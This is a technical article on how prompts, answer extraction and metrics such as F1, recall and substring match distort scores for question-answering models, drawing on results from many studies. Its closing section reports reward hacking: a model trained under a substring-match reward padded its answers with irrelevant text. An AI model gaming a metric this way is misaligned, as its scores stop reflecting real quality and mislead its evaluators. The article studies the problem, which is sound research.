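According to the paper, the instruction raised ROUGE-L's tau from 0.5 to 0.8. But the scores in its appendix give a smaller rise for ROUGE-L, from 0.71 to 0.81, and a rise from 0.52 to 0.81 for F1. Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, ROUGE-L had three in the wrong order without the instruction and two with it, so its improvement amounts to one pair. F1 went from five pairs in the wrong order to two.

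One remaining error is F1's ranking of the two best models. The students rated Claude above GPT-3.5 Turbo under both prompts (4.04 to 3.58 with the instruction). GPT-3.5 Turbo had the higher F1 score under both, although the instruction cut its lead from 5.3 points to 1.6.

### Why Claude's win rate fell

Claude's F1 rose on both question-answering sets, but its win rate fell by 5 points on Natural Questions and 11 on NarrativeQA. Natural Questions had 104 questions, so the 5-point fall could be due to chance. The 11-point fall on NarrativeQA, which had 182 questions, is less likely to be due to chance.

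The shorter answers may have left out something useful, or the judge may have favoured the longer ones, as model judges often do. An and colleagues had told the judge not to reward details that were not in the reference.

A model's win rate also depends on its opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The opponent presumably received the length instruction as well, because its own win rate is listed as exactly 50% under both prompts. A model can therefore improve and still win less often. The human rating of a GPT-3.5 Turbo version with a shorter context window rose from 2.89 to 3.30, but its win rate fell from 50% to 42% because the standard GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating rose further, from 3.00 to 3.58.

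The human study gives some evidence about whether the judges prefer long answers. With the instruction, Claude's human rating rose from 3.08 to 4.04. Its win rate also rose under the GPT-4 judge, from 53% to 61%, but fell under the GPT-3.5 judge, from 77% to 64%. GPT-3.5 therefore probably did favour long answers. The evidence that GPT-4 did is weaker. On NarrativeQA, Llama 2's answers became 116 words shorter and its win rate rose by 14 points, which a simple preference for length would not produce.

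The instruction seems to have changed content as well as length. With it, the number of Claude's ratings that were a 1 or a 2, the levels for answers that were unhelpful or mostly off the question, fell from 79 of 255 to 29. The students may have marked some answers down for length alone, but excessive length was a minor fault on the rating scale. Some of the gain in F1 may therefore reflect better answers.

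None of this shows what happened on NarrativeQA, because the human study reported only combined results for questions and summaries. Claude's answers improved overall but may have lost useful details on NarrativeQA.

### What the word count reveals

A length instruction also gives the model information about the answer. If the reference answer to a question about a research paper is "no", the prompt asks for one word, which rules out any explanation and makes "yes", "no" and "unanswerable" more likely. If the question asks which datasets the researchers used, a requested length of one word suggests a single dataset and eight words suggests a list. Someone with a real question would not know the length of the answer in advance.

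The length hint probably helps a model most when it has not found the relevant passage and has to guess. Every model receives the same hint, so it should distort comparisons between models less than it inflates their scores. An evaluator could estimate the inflation by rerunning the test with one typical length for all questions.

The problem is much smaller for summaries, because knowing that a summary has 50 words reveals little about its content. Yen and colleagues use the length instruction only for summaries and rely on worked examples for short answers.

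### Worked examples

A worked example is a sample question with its answer, placed in the prompt before the real question. Yen and colleagues include two in nearly all their tasks. A full example would also include its document, but half of their NarrativeQA documents have more than 73,000 tokens, and two of that length would not fit in a 128,000-token context window. The researchers therefore replace each example's document with a short placeholder. The model can still see what an answer looks like, although it can't learn from these examples how to find one.

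Examples in the prompt show the typical length of an answer without revealing the length of any particular one. They need to be representative. If both sample answers are names, a model may be less likely to answer "yes" or to abstain.

Yen and colleagues tested 11 models with and without the examples on inputs of 128,000 tokens, averaging three runs. Some were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows results for two sets of questions about novels from ∞Bench, an earlier collection of long-text tasks. One set asks for free-form answers, scored by ROUGE, and the other is multiple choice.

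| Model | Free answer, no examples | Free answer, two examples | Multiple choice, no examples | Multiple choice, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 29.8 | 48.6 | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 47.1 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.4 | 47.2 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 29.1 | 37.9 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 36.1 | 36.6 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
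| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.8 | 19.7 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 31.3 | 31.6 | 43.0 | 40.7 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on free answers than both its instruction-tuned version and the August version of GPT-4o. With examples, both scored higher than the base model. Adding examples also narrowed the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o from 19 points to 3.

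The multiple-choice results suggest that the examples mostly changed the form of the answers. If the examples had helped the models understand the novels better, multiple-choice scores should have risen too. Ten of the 11 models gained on free answers and one stayed the same, but on multiple choice five gained and six lost. Five also gained and six lost on Natural Questions, where substring match ignores extra words.

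One reason for adding the examples was to make the benchmark usable for base models, but those models gained at most half a point on free-form answers. They gained more on tasks with a strict output format. The score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.1 to 7.5 on a task that requires a ranked list of ten passage numbers.

Including examples in the prompt can also lower scores. On a task that requires looking up a random string in a very long list, the May version of GPT-4o scored 99.3 without examples and 36.7 with them, while the August version scored 100 both times. An evaluator who adds examples should therefore also run each task at least once without them.

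### Fixed word limits

Papers on conversation memory often set the same answer-length limit for every question. *RecMem*, for example, keeps the limit "less than 5 words" on LoCoMo. Like worked examples, a fixed limit reveals nothing about the answer to any particular question.

Its effect on F1 depends on the references. A model that obeys can write at most four words. If those include the whole reference, its F1 is at least 0.40 for a one-word reference and 0.67 for a two-word one. But four words can't match a long reference. Even if all four are correct, F1 is at most

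8 / (4 + *r*)

where *r* is the number of words in the reference. This is 0.57 for a ten-word reference and 0.42 for a 15-word one. The limit suits a dataset of names and dates, but on Qasper, where many references are much longer, it would replace a penalty for surplus words with a penalty for missing ones.

### One prompt for all models or one for each

A shared prompt may suit some models better than others. The code for ∞Bench had separate prompt templates for GPT-4 and for open models. Yen and colleagues used the open-model template for the newer Llama models, which the code did not yet support. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 2.2% on the multiple-choice questions, far below chance. When Yen and colleagues used their own prompt and their own program for reading the answers, the model scored 36%, even without examples.

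A separate prompt for each model avoids such failures but makes the scores harder to compare, as with Claude's answer tags in ZeroSCROLLS.

*RecMem* tested three rival memory systems on LoCoMo with the answering prompts their developers had written. It used RecMem's prompt for two simpler setups, one that reads the full conversation and one that only searches it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for all six systems, including RecMem.

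| System | Answering prompt | F1 | Judge | F1 ÷ judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | RecMem's | 42.3 | 76.4 | 0.55 |
| RecMem | RecMem's | 38.5 | 72.5 | 0.53 |
| MemoryOS | Its own | 45.6 | 63.6 | 0.72 |
| A-MEM | Its own | 36.4 | 60.8 | 0.60 |
| Mem0 | Its own | 42.9 | 58.6 | 0.73 |
| Search only | RecMem's | 30.9 | 49.7 | 0.62 |

The three systems that share a prompt rank in the same order under F1 and the judge. Every difference between the two rankings involves MemoryOS or Mem0, which had higher F1 relative to their judge scores, perhaps because their prompts produce shorter answers. The ratios in the last column are only a rough guide, because wrong answers can also earn some F1 and the judge makes mistakes. With GPT-4.1-mini, the ratios were closer together, from 0.58 to 0.68, and only MemoryOS and A-MEM changed places between the two rankings.

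On LongMemEval, *RecMem* gave every system the same basic answering prompt so that score differences would mainly reflect the memory systems. But the prompt came from RecMem's developers, who may have refined it while working on their own system, so sharing it doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison. A prompt written by someone with no system in the test would be better.

Identical wording can affect models differently. Hakim gave small and large models the same instruction to be brief. The large models' responses became 60% shorter, falling from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but the small models' became only 15% shorter. If an evaluator adds this kind of instruction to a benchmark scored by F1, the large models may gain more simply because they shorten their answers more.

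### Models that still ignore the prompt

All these methods depend on the model following the prompt. LongChat wrote about 40 words too many on NarrativeQA even when its prompt gave the exact word count. Every model that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes exceeded their three-word limit.

The same problem occurred in *Contri(e)ve* (2024), which describes a system for answering questions about researchers and their institutions. The prompt asked for only the key words of the answer, but the model sometimes gave full sentences, such as "The University of Waterloo is located in Waterloo, Ontario, Canada."

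*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) tested models that rate how relevant a search result is. The prompt specified a label for the final score, but FLAN-T5-large gave only a number, and Llama 3 8B used several different forms. The scoring program accepted some alternatives but still could not read about 1.7% of Llama 3 8B's outputs. It read every output from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

Exact lengths are especially difficult for models to produce. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked 26 models to write texts of a specified length and scored how closely they matched it. Only o3-mini, Claude Sonnet with extended reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 or more, with o3-mini the best at 75.4. Nineteen of the 26 scored lowest on summarisation. A limit of a few words should be easier to meet, because the test includes texts of over 4,000 words, on which no model consistently scored above 40. The results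 are more worrying for summaries, where Yen and colleagues rely on length instructions.

Worked examples can also fail to secure the requested format. Yen and colleagues found that even with examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added conversational text around its answers on NarrativeQA. Its F1 was lower than that of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a much smaller model, although a model judge ranked Claude higher.

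### When a stricter prompt makes answers worse

A stricter prompt can also remove correct content, as the fall in Llama-2-13B's recall in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* suggests. F1 may still rise then, so an evaluator who looks only at F1 would miss the loss.

A length instruction may not help models that don't write too much. When An and colleagues asked for summaries of hotel reviews, ChatGLM2's were on average 23 words shorter than the references. With the exact length in the prompt, they were 11 words too long, their ROUGE-L fell from 17.6 to 16.6, and their win rate fell from 24% to 17%.

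A length limit on the whole response can also leave no room for reasoning. This matters most for questions that combine several facts, such as those in MuSiQue. An evaluator can apply the limit only to the final answer and let the model reason first, but a program must then extract that answer before scoring it.

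## Extracting or shortening the answer before scoring

An evaluator can edit the output instead of changing the prompt or the metric. Answer extraction copies the final answer from a longer response, and shortening rewrites the response as a phrase. Both remove extra words before scoring, but both can also produce an answer that the model did not give.

### From the first line to a language model

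Suppose a model answers the question about *Ghostbusters II*, "How is Oscar related to Dana?", with these three lines:

> Oscar is a baby who appears early in the script.
>
> Answer: He is her son.
>
> Explanation: A man calls him a good-looking kid.

This invented response has 19 words after normalisation, and the reference is "her son". The table shows what each method would pass to the scoring code.

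| Method | Text scored | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No extraction | The whole response | 0.19 |
| Keep the first line | Oscar is a baby who appears early in the script. | 0.00 |
| Read the text between "Answer:" and "Explanation:" | He is her son. | 0.67 |
| Match a pattern: the words after "is" in that text | her son | 1.00 |
| Ask a language model to shorten the response | son | 0.67 |

Keeping only the first line of the output works for a model that answers immediately and elaborates on later lines, but here it removes the answer, as it would for any model that reasons before answering.

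Labels and tags solve that problem if the model writes them. The program reads only the marked text, wherever it appears, but keeps any extra words within it, such as "He is".

A pattern is a rule about the form of the answer. The pattern in the table works only because the program has already found the right line. Applied to the whole response, it would stop at the first "is" and return "a baby who appears early in the script", which scores 0. Patterns work better for numbers and option letters than for free phrases.

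A language model can handle any wording, but it may cut too much. In this example, "her son" would get an F1 of 1, but the equally reasonable "son" would get 0.67. The risk grows with the length of the reference. A 20-word answer that contains all the words of a ten-word reference scores 0.67, and cutting it to three of those ten words lowers the score to 0.46.

### Light parsing in a linguistics challenge

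Even simple extraction can change which model ranks higher. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The prompt asked for a list of answers after the label "Answer:", followed by an explanation. The scoring program compared answers with references by position, so one missing line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong.

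The researchers wrote a script that removed markdown and item labels and repaired lists written on a single line. The scores below combine exact match with a measure of shared character sequences.

| Model | Before parsing | After parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |
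| Qwen 3.7 Max | 35.9 | 39.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

GLM gained 14.5 points and overtook DeepSeek and Qwen. Gemini overtook GPT, so it went to the olympiad's human jury instead of GPT, because the organisers sent the two frontier models with the highest scores. The jury gave Claude 79.5 and Gemini 60.5, closer to their parsed scores than to their raw ones, although it also marked the explanations.

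A model's rate of following the format poorly predicted how much parsing raised its score. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Kimi all had the expected line format on 92.9% of tasks before parsing and on every task afterwards, but their gains ranged from 0 to 14 points. With only 14 tasks, repairing a single one could move the average by several points.

The challenge also had a contest for small models, with 46 outside teams. At least 34 teams wrote their own extraction patterns. The winner scored 19.8, while the organisers' baseline scored 9.4 with the same Qwen model, so Sánchez and colleagues attribute the difference to how the winning team generated and handled outputs. The researchers' own parsing script barely changed the contest scores because the teams had already dealt with the format.

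### Repairing malformed outputs

Some outputs need repair before a program can read them. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, asked five models to collect facts from 52 research papers, such as sample sizes and the variables each study compared. The output had to be a JSON list under a specified key, such as "answers". In one setting, the model read all the papers from a field together (107,000 to 176,000 tokens). In the other, it processed each paper separately and then combined the results.

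| Model | Malformed, papers together (%) | Malformed, per paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.9 | 65.4 |

When Qwen 3.5 9B read the papers one at a time, 240 of its 255 malformed outputs used the wrong key, such as "data" instead of "answers". A fixed rule can rename the key without changing the content. When the model read the papers together, all 66 of its malformed outputs were empty lists, which contain nothing to extract.

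Before scoring, Tan and colleagues applied fixed repair rules and a rescue step that used a language model. The rescue step is riskier than renaming a key, because the model might add a fact missing from the original output.

The paper gives scores only after repair, but repair probably raised Qwen 3.5 9B's scores a lot. On questions that required linking several details about variables, the model scored 42.6 when it read the papers one at a time and 20.3 when it read them together. If malformed outputs had scored zero and were equally common on every question, the 42.6 would have been about 15, and reading the papers one at a time would have looked worse than reading them together.

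### Shortening every system's answers

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, used a language model to shorten every answer in a comparison of memory systems. The systems' own prompts produced answers of different lengths and styles, and the researchers did not want F1 to reward those differences. The shortening prompt contained the question and the system's answer, but not the reference. It asked for the "shortest possible string that still accurately answers the question". These are the F1 scores on LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations:

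| System | Before shortening | After shortening | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 | 6.96 |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 | 1.64 |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 | 3.17 |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 | 3.15 |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 | 4.82 |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 | 0.72 |

MemTree passes MemoryOS and LightMem passes Mem0, but the scores in each pair are close enough that chance could affect their order. Zep's lead over the second-best system changes more, growing from 0.2 to 4.4 points.

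The new order also agrees better with the study's model judge. Of the 15 possible pairs of systems, F1 and the judge disagreed on three before shortening and on one afterwards. (The judge's published average for MemTree is higher than any of the four category scores it combines, but recalculating it leaves the order unchanged.)

However, extra words explain only a small part of the difference between F1 and the judge's score. The judge accepted 77.8% of Zep's answers, about 35 points more than their F1 after shortening. Different wording and a lenient judge probably explain much of the rest, as in Singh's LoCoMo test.

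In an example from the paper, shortening a right answer lifts its score back above that of a wrong one. The question asks when Caroline went to a support group, and the reference is "7 May 2023". A full sentence with the right date scores 0.38, while the wrong answer "8 May 2023" scores 0.67. Shortened to "May 7, 2023", the right answer scores 0.86. It would score 1 under the usual normalisation, but this calculation counts the comma as a word. If Wu and colleagues scored the whole comparison this way, full stops would count as words too, and some of the gains in the table may come from deleting them.

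Shortening can also change the content of an answer. If a response hedges between two dates, the shortening model has to choose one, and the tested system is then scored on that choice. On questions about a famous novel, the shortening model may even correct a wrong answer using what it learned about the book in training. A program can catch many such changes by flagging any short answer that contains a word not in the original.

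### Reading the wrong part of the response

An extractor that misreads long responses can make training appear to improve a model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. Their multiple-choice prompts asked for a line with "The answer is" followed by a letter. Instead of looking for that line, the scoring program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model chose B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the program recorded D.

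Scoring responses without first looking for the requested answer line penalised models that explained their answers. On one test, the fine-tuned model appeared to be 29.8 points better than the original, but the gain disappeared when the scoring program looked for that line first.

The corrected program still searches the rest of the response if the line is missing. The line was missing from 24% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses to the Greek questions, so the search method still matters for those responses.

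Kirouane and Petrocheilos found another extraction error in the same code. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, the reverse of English, so the program read 114.200 (114,200 in English) as 114.2. This error caused it to mark five correct answers wrong, which lowered the model's maths score by less than half a point. The program might also accept a wrong answer, because it would read 3,5 as 35.

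### Strict and lenient scores side by side

Many programs look for the answer in the requested place and search more loosely if they don't find it. This can favour the models that follow the format least. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, found this on their own leaderboard of multiple-choice questions about Taiwan. Models had to put the letter of their answer in a LaTeX box. If there was no box, the program took a letter from the start of the response or, failing that, any option letter in the text.

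Answers written in the box were scored strictly and the rest leniently, so how strictly a model was scored depended on how often it wrote the box. With four options, a letter picked at random from the text is right about a quarter of the time, whereas a strict program gives no credit for a missing answer. One model wrote the box on 6% of the exam questions but ranked two places above a model that wrote it on 95%.

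In October 2026 the leaderboard switched to counting only boxed answers. The correction changed 185 of its 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points. The median change was a fall of 2.4 points. The leaderboard now shows a lenient score beside each strict one, and the lenient program reads every response the same way.

The scores of one model, Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, show why both columns are useful:

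| Questions | Answers in a box (%) | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National examinations | 32.2 | 16.5 | 47.9 |
| Everyday life in Taiwan | 67.0 | 38.8 | 55.4 |

The model's strict score is far higher on questions about everyday life than on examination questions, mainly because it put its answers in a box more often, not because it knew much more. It was right on about half of the examination questions it answered in a box (16.5 out of 32.2), which is close to its lenient score.

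The strict score measures how well a model does under the stated rules. Huang and colleagues report the effect of training a model on Taiwanese material under both scores, but argue that only the lenient one holds the format constant. Seven models trained on such material ranked an average of 6.9 places higher on everyday questions than on examinations under the strict score, and 15.6 places higher under the lenient one.

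An older comparison by the same team gives a less reliable estimate of the effect of extraction. On one civics subject, a model scored 20.8% with pattern matching and 93.9% with boxed answers. But the prompt in the first test contained only the question, while the prompt in the second also included instructions on how to answer. The 73-point difference therefore combines the effects of the prompt and the extractor.

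### Keeping the extractor fair

A fair extractor applies the same rule to every response. Running the same program on every model does not guarantee this. The first OpenTWBench program ran on every model, but it applied one rule to models that wrote the box and another to those that didn't. An evaluator who shortens answers should also shorten the brief ones, because otherwise the shortener's mistakes and corrections affect only the wordy models.

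People also need to check a sample of the extracted answers against the full responses, starting with responses in which the program found no answer. In an early OpenTWBench test, the prompt used a traditional Chinese character as the sample answer instead of a letter from A to D. Mistral-Large-675B copied the style and answered with Chinese characters throughout. On one subject, 827 of its 828 responses marked unreadable were real answers. The model came last with 58.2%, but after the researchers corrected the prompt, it came first with 83.9%. The same mistake made only 17 of Qwen3.8-27B's 60,389 responses unreadable, so a check on that model alone would probably have missed the problem.

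The sample to check should include readable responses from every model as well as unreadable ones, because the programs that took the last option or misread Greek numbers returned wrong answers rather than none. The checker needs to decide only whether the extracted text is the answer the response gives. Pattern matching fails more often for some models than for others, which is one reason some evaluators use trained matchers instead.

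Neither the extraction program nor the person checking its output should see the reference answer during extraction. Suppose a response says that Oscar is "her son or her nephew" and the reference answer is "her son". An extractor that has access to the reference answer can return only "her son", which gives the model full marks even though its response didn't choose between the two.

The linguistics challenge suggests how much access to the reference answers can raise a score. Sánchez and colleagues used the references to pick the best-scoring of four mid-sized models for each task. This combination scored 33.5, while the best of the four alone scored 23.2. They present the result only as an upper limit, since nobody could make that choice without the answers. An extractor given the reference makes the same kind of choice within a single response. In effect, it checks whether the right answer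 appears anywhere in the text, which recall does more simply and openly.

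## Metrics that do not penalise surplus words

An evaluator can also change the metric instead of the prompt or the output. Recall and substring match check only whether the words of the reference appear in the answer, so a correct sentence scores as much as a correct phrase, but some wrong answers that contain those words also get full marks.

### How well recall agrees with human marks

The main evidence for recall comes from a 2023 study, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. It tested Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, a set of questions that each continue a conversation. The reference answers average about two words in the first two sets and 11 in TopiOCQA. The models read four or eight retrieved Wikipedia passages, not whole documents. The prompt told them to answer from the passages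 but did not ask for a short answer, so their long answers did not ignore a requested format.

The 1,200 responses that the graduate students marked were 100 per model and dataset, all from questions for which the search had found the right passage. Two students marked each response and agreed 92% of the time, and a third mark settled the rest. These are the average scores for the responses they judged correct and wrong:

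| Metric | 961 correct responses | 239 wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The gap between correct and wrong responses averages 0.62 in recall and 0.35 in F1. At least half of the correct responses contained every word of the reference answer.

Of the 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 60.8% were merely more elaborate than the reference. For example, one question was about the theatre where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a residential artist, and the reference was "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca repeated most of the question, added the composer's name and ended with "at the Ars Nova Theater in New York City". Its answer has 20 words after normalisation, so the F1 is 6/23 (0.26), although the recall is 1.

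The next largest group, 10.8%, were answers to open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was. Recall helps much less with these. Flan-T5's answer about Nixon's resignation contains only 4 of the reference's 15 words, for a recall of 0.27, and two of those four are "was" and "of".

The study also measured how closely each metric's scores followed the human marks across all 1,200 responses, using Spearman's correlation, which is 100 when two rankings agree perfectly. The correlation was 47 for F1, 53 for substring match, 60 for recall and 67 for the GPT-4 judge. Recall probably did better than substring match because it gives partial credit, which matters when a reference is 11 words long and few answers repeat it exactly.

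### A reversed ranking

The study then scored the four models on the full datasets and compared them with FiD, a much smaller reader fine-tuned separately on each dataset. FiD had learned to give short answers, so its F1 and recall are nearly equal.

| Model | Natural Questions, F1 | Natural Questions, recall | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, recall | TopiOCQA, F1 | TopiOCQA, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
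| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 | 33.5 | 57.5 | 26.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 66.8 | 34.3 | 67.4 |
| Llama 2 | 9.8 | 59.3 | 15.2 | 69.8 | 22.8 | 61.4 |

On Natural Questions, FiD leads GPT-3.5 by 38 points under F1 but trails it by 3.5 under recall. Llama 2 moves from last place under F1 to first under recall. However, Flan-T5, whose training data included HotpotQA, leads on that dataset under both metrics.

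GPT-3.5's small lead in recall doesn't show that it was right more often than FiD, because long wrong answers also get some recall. If its correct and wrong answers averaged the same recall as in the human study (0.85 and 0.23), it was right on about 56% of the questions. FiD's wrong answers were short, so their recall was probably lower. If they averaged 0.10, and its correct answers also averaged 0.85, FiD was right on about 59%. These rough estimates suggest that the two systems were about equally accurate and that most of FiD's lead under F1 came from its short answers. The comparison also reflects more than reading ability, because FiD read up to 100 passages per question on this dataset and GPT-3.5 read eight.

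### Where substring match works

Substring match is stricter than recall because the whole reference must appear in one piece. Yen and colleagues use it in HELMET for four sets of factual questions over retrieved passages, and for tasks that involve finding a number or a random identifier in a long input. They say only that they follow earlier work, but the metric suits these tasks. A random identifier has one correct form, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to contain it by chance. Names have a few forms, but datasets often list the alternatives.

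Yen and colleagues chose a model judge for NarrativeQA because correct answers in preliminary tests often shared few words with the reference answers, which can be long and worded in many ways.

Substring match can also reject a correct answer because of word order. Against the reference "7 May 2023", the answer "May 7, 2023" has a recall of 1 but fails substring match. With very short references, substring match can accept wrong answers if the code compares characters instead of whole words. The reference "no" appears inside "know", so "I do not know" would count as correct.

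Neither metric helps a model that abstains in its own words instead of writing "unanswerable", and recall can also penalise caution in general. When models in the 2023 study were told to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, GPT-3.5's recall on Natural Questions fell from 58.0 to 34.1. The search had found the annotated passage for only 37% of the questions, so many of those refusals were reasonable. But GPT-3.5 also declined to answer 39% of the questions for which it had that passage.

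### Keywords and ignored words

Recall and F1 treat every word as equally important. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tried to correct this in a benchmark with English and Chinese questions on inputs of 16,000 to 256,000 words. In its example, the reference answer is "Attention is all you need". The answer "CNN is all you need" gets an F1 of 0.80, while "Attention matters" gets only 0.29, although it contains the important word.

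Their metric works in three steps:

1. Annotators mark the keywords in each reference in advance. The program calculates what share of them the model's answer contains.
2. If that share does not exceed a threshold (0.4 for English, 0.2 for Chinese), the answer scores 0.
3. Otherwise, the program deletes common words such as "of" from the answer and the reference and calculates F1 on what remains.

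Yuan and colleagues chose the words to delete by taking the 100 words from two models' outputs that most often matched a reference and having annotators pick out the uninformative ones. Two people marked the keywords in 955 references in a day.

If "attention" is the keyword, "CNN is all you need" scores 0. But the result depends on which words the annotators mark as keywords. Suppose the reference is "London, England" and the model answers "Manchester, England". If only "London" is a keyword, the answer scores 0. If both words are keywords, the answer contains half of them, so it passes the threshold and keeps its F1 of 0.50.

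Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by scoring one model, ChatGLM3-6B, on a set of Chinese questions. The model can process about 32,000 tokens, or only about an eighth of a 256,000-word input. If the answers are spread evenly through the text, it should find about 12.5% of them. They had also replaced names and phrases in the text so that models could not answer from memory.

| Metric | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
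|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary F1 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| With keyword threshold | 57.7 | 52.2 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 15.5 |
| With threshold and ignored words | 51.2 | 46.3 | 20.7 | 14.2 | 8.4 |

On the longest inputs, the model's ordinary F1 score is more than twice the expected maximum, so much of it probably comes from chance matches. The full metric lowers the score below that maximum, but so would any change that reduced scores enough, and the researchers did not compare the new scores with human marks. The full metric also lowers the score by 15 points at 16,000 words, where the model can read the whole input, so it may have removed some marks the model deserved. What the threshold row measures is unclear, because this dataset has no annotated keywords, according to another part of the paper.

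This metric mainly removes undeserved credit. Its final step is still to calculate F1, so it reduces the penalty for surplus words only if they are on its ignored list. If that list includes "are" and "from", the score for "One Direction are from London, England" rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Ten surplus content words, such as names, would lower the score as much as before.

### Wrong answers with full marks

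The three metrics treat the following invented answers to "Where are One Direction from?" very differently. The reference is again "London, England".

| Answer | Correct? | F1 | Recall | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They come from the city of London, England | Yes | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| London, England, Dublin, Ireland, or Cardiff, Wales | No, lists three places | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| They are from Dublin, not London, England | No, denies the reference | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
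| The English capital | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three answers each have seven words after normalisation and contain both words of the reference, so each has an F1 of 4/9 and a recall of 2/2. Because F1 gives all three the same score, just under half marks, it is no better than recall at detecting the list or the denial. The keyword threshold would also accept all three.

Uncertain models sometimes list candidate answers, which is the most direct way to inflate recall. At the extreme, an answer that copied out the whole document would get a recall of 1 whenever the reference is a phrase from the text.

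Repeating the question can have the same effect. If the question is whether *Dracula* or *Pistacia* has more species, and the reference is "Dracula", the wrong answer "Between Dracula and Pistacia, Pistacia has more species" gets full recall. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found this problem when it checked whether models used linked names they had been shown from a structured knowledge base. In 208 of the cases that earned credit, the expected name was already part of the subject's name in the question. After a model judge checked whether the answers stated the link, the estimated rate of use fell only from 93.1% to 90.5%.

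### How often these errors happen

For short answers, such errors seem to be rare. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), a study of attacks that slip false information into prompts, checked 200 substring-match results by hand and found no mistakes. The models had followed an instruction to give short, exact answers, so there were few surplus words to cause errors. *Problem Solved?* (2025), which extracted facts from forms and similar documents, reviewed 37 outputs that failed exact match but passed substring match, and accepted them all. With so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 8%.

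*SanSi* (2026) tested answers with a few extra words on a larger scale. It trained a question-answering model with several rewards, and under one of them 17.5% of the answers contained the whole reference plus extra text, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". The grader accepted 95.6% of these and classed only 1.2% as hedging between several answers. Under another reward, average answer length doubled to 5.5 words and F1 fell from 39.5 to 29.1, but the share of answers graded correct hardly changed (37.0% to 37.5%). Surplus words were not a way of guessing several times in this experiment, though the answers were far shorter than a chat model's usual sentences.

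Denials are more likely in some tasks than in others. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied conversations in which a user suggests a right or wrong answer after the model's first reply. A model that rejects the right suggestion may write "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes substring match when the reference is "Edward Hopper". Tran had a language model read Mistral's long answers in full, and screened the other models' long answers with a pattern that matches negation. Questions about a novel seldom invite such replies, but a question with a false premise might.

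Missed paraphrases may be a bigger problem than undeserved credit. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) used word matching and a model judge to test whether invented social-work notes expressed 17,722 facts. The judge found 4,586 facts (26%) that word matching had missed, even with a list of synonyms. Word matching found only 193 facts (1.1%) that the judge considered absent or contradicted. Nobody had checked the judge against human marks, and finding facts in notes differs from answering questions. Still, the imbalance is consistent with the low scores that correct but differently worded answers get.

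### When training rewards recall

These error rates come from models that were not trained to maximise the metric. Such training can reward a model for exploiting it. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and compared exact match, substring match and F1 as rewards. Under substring match, the model often produced long responses that contained the correct answer among irrelevant information. F1 gave the best final results.

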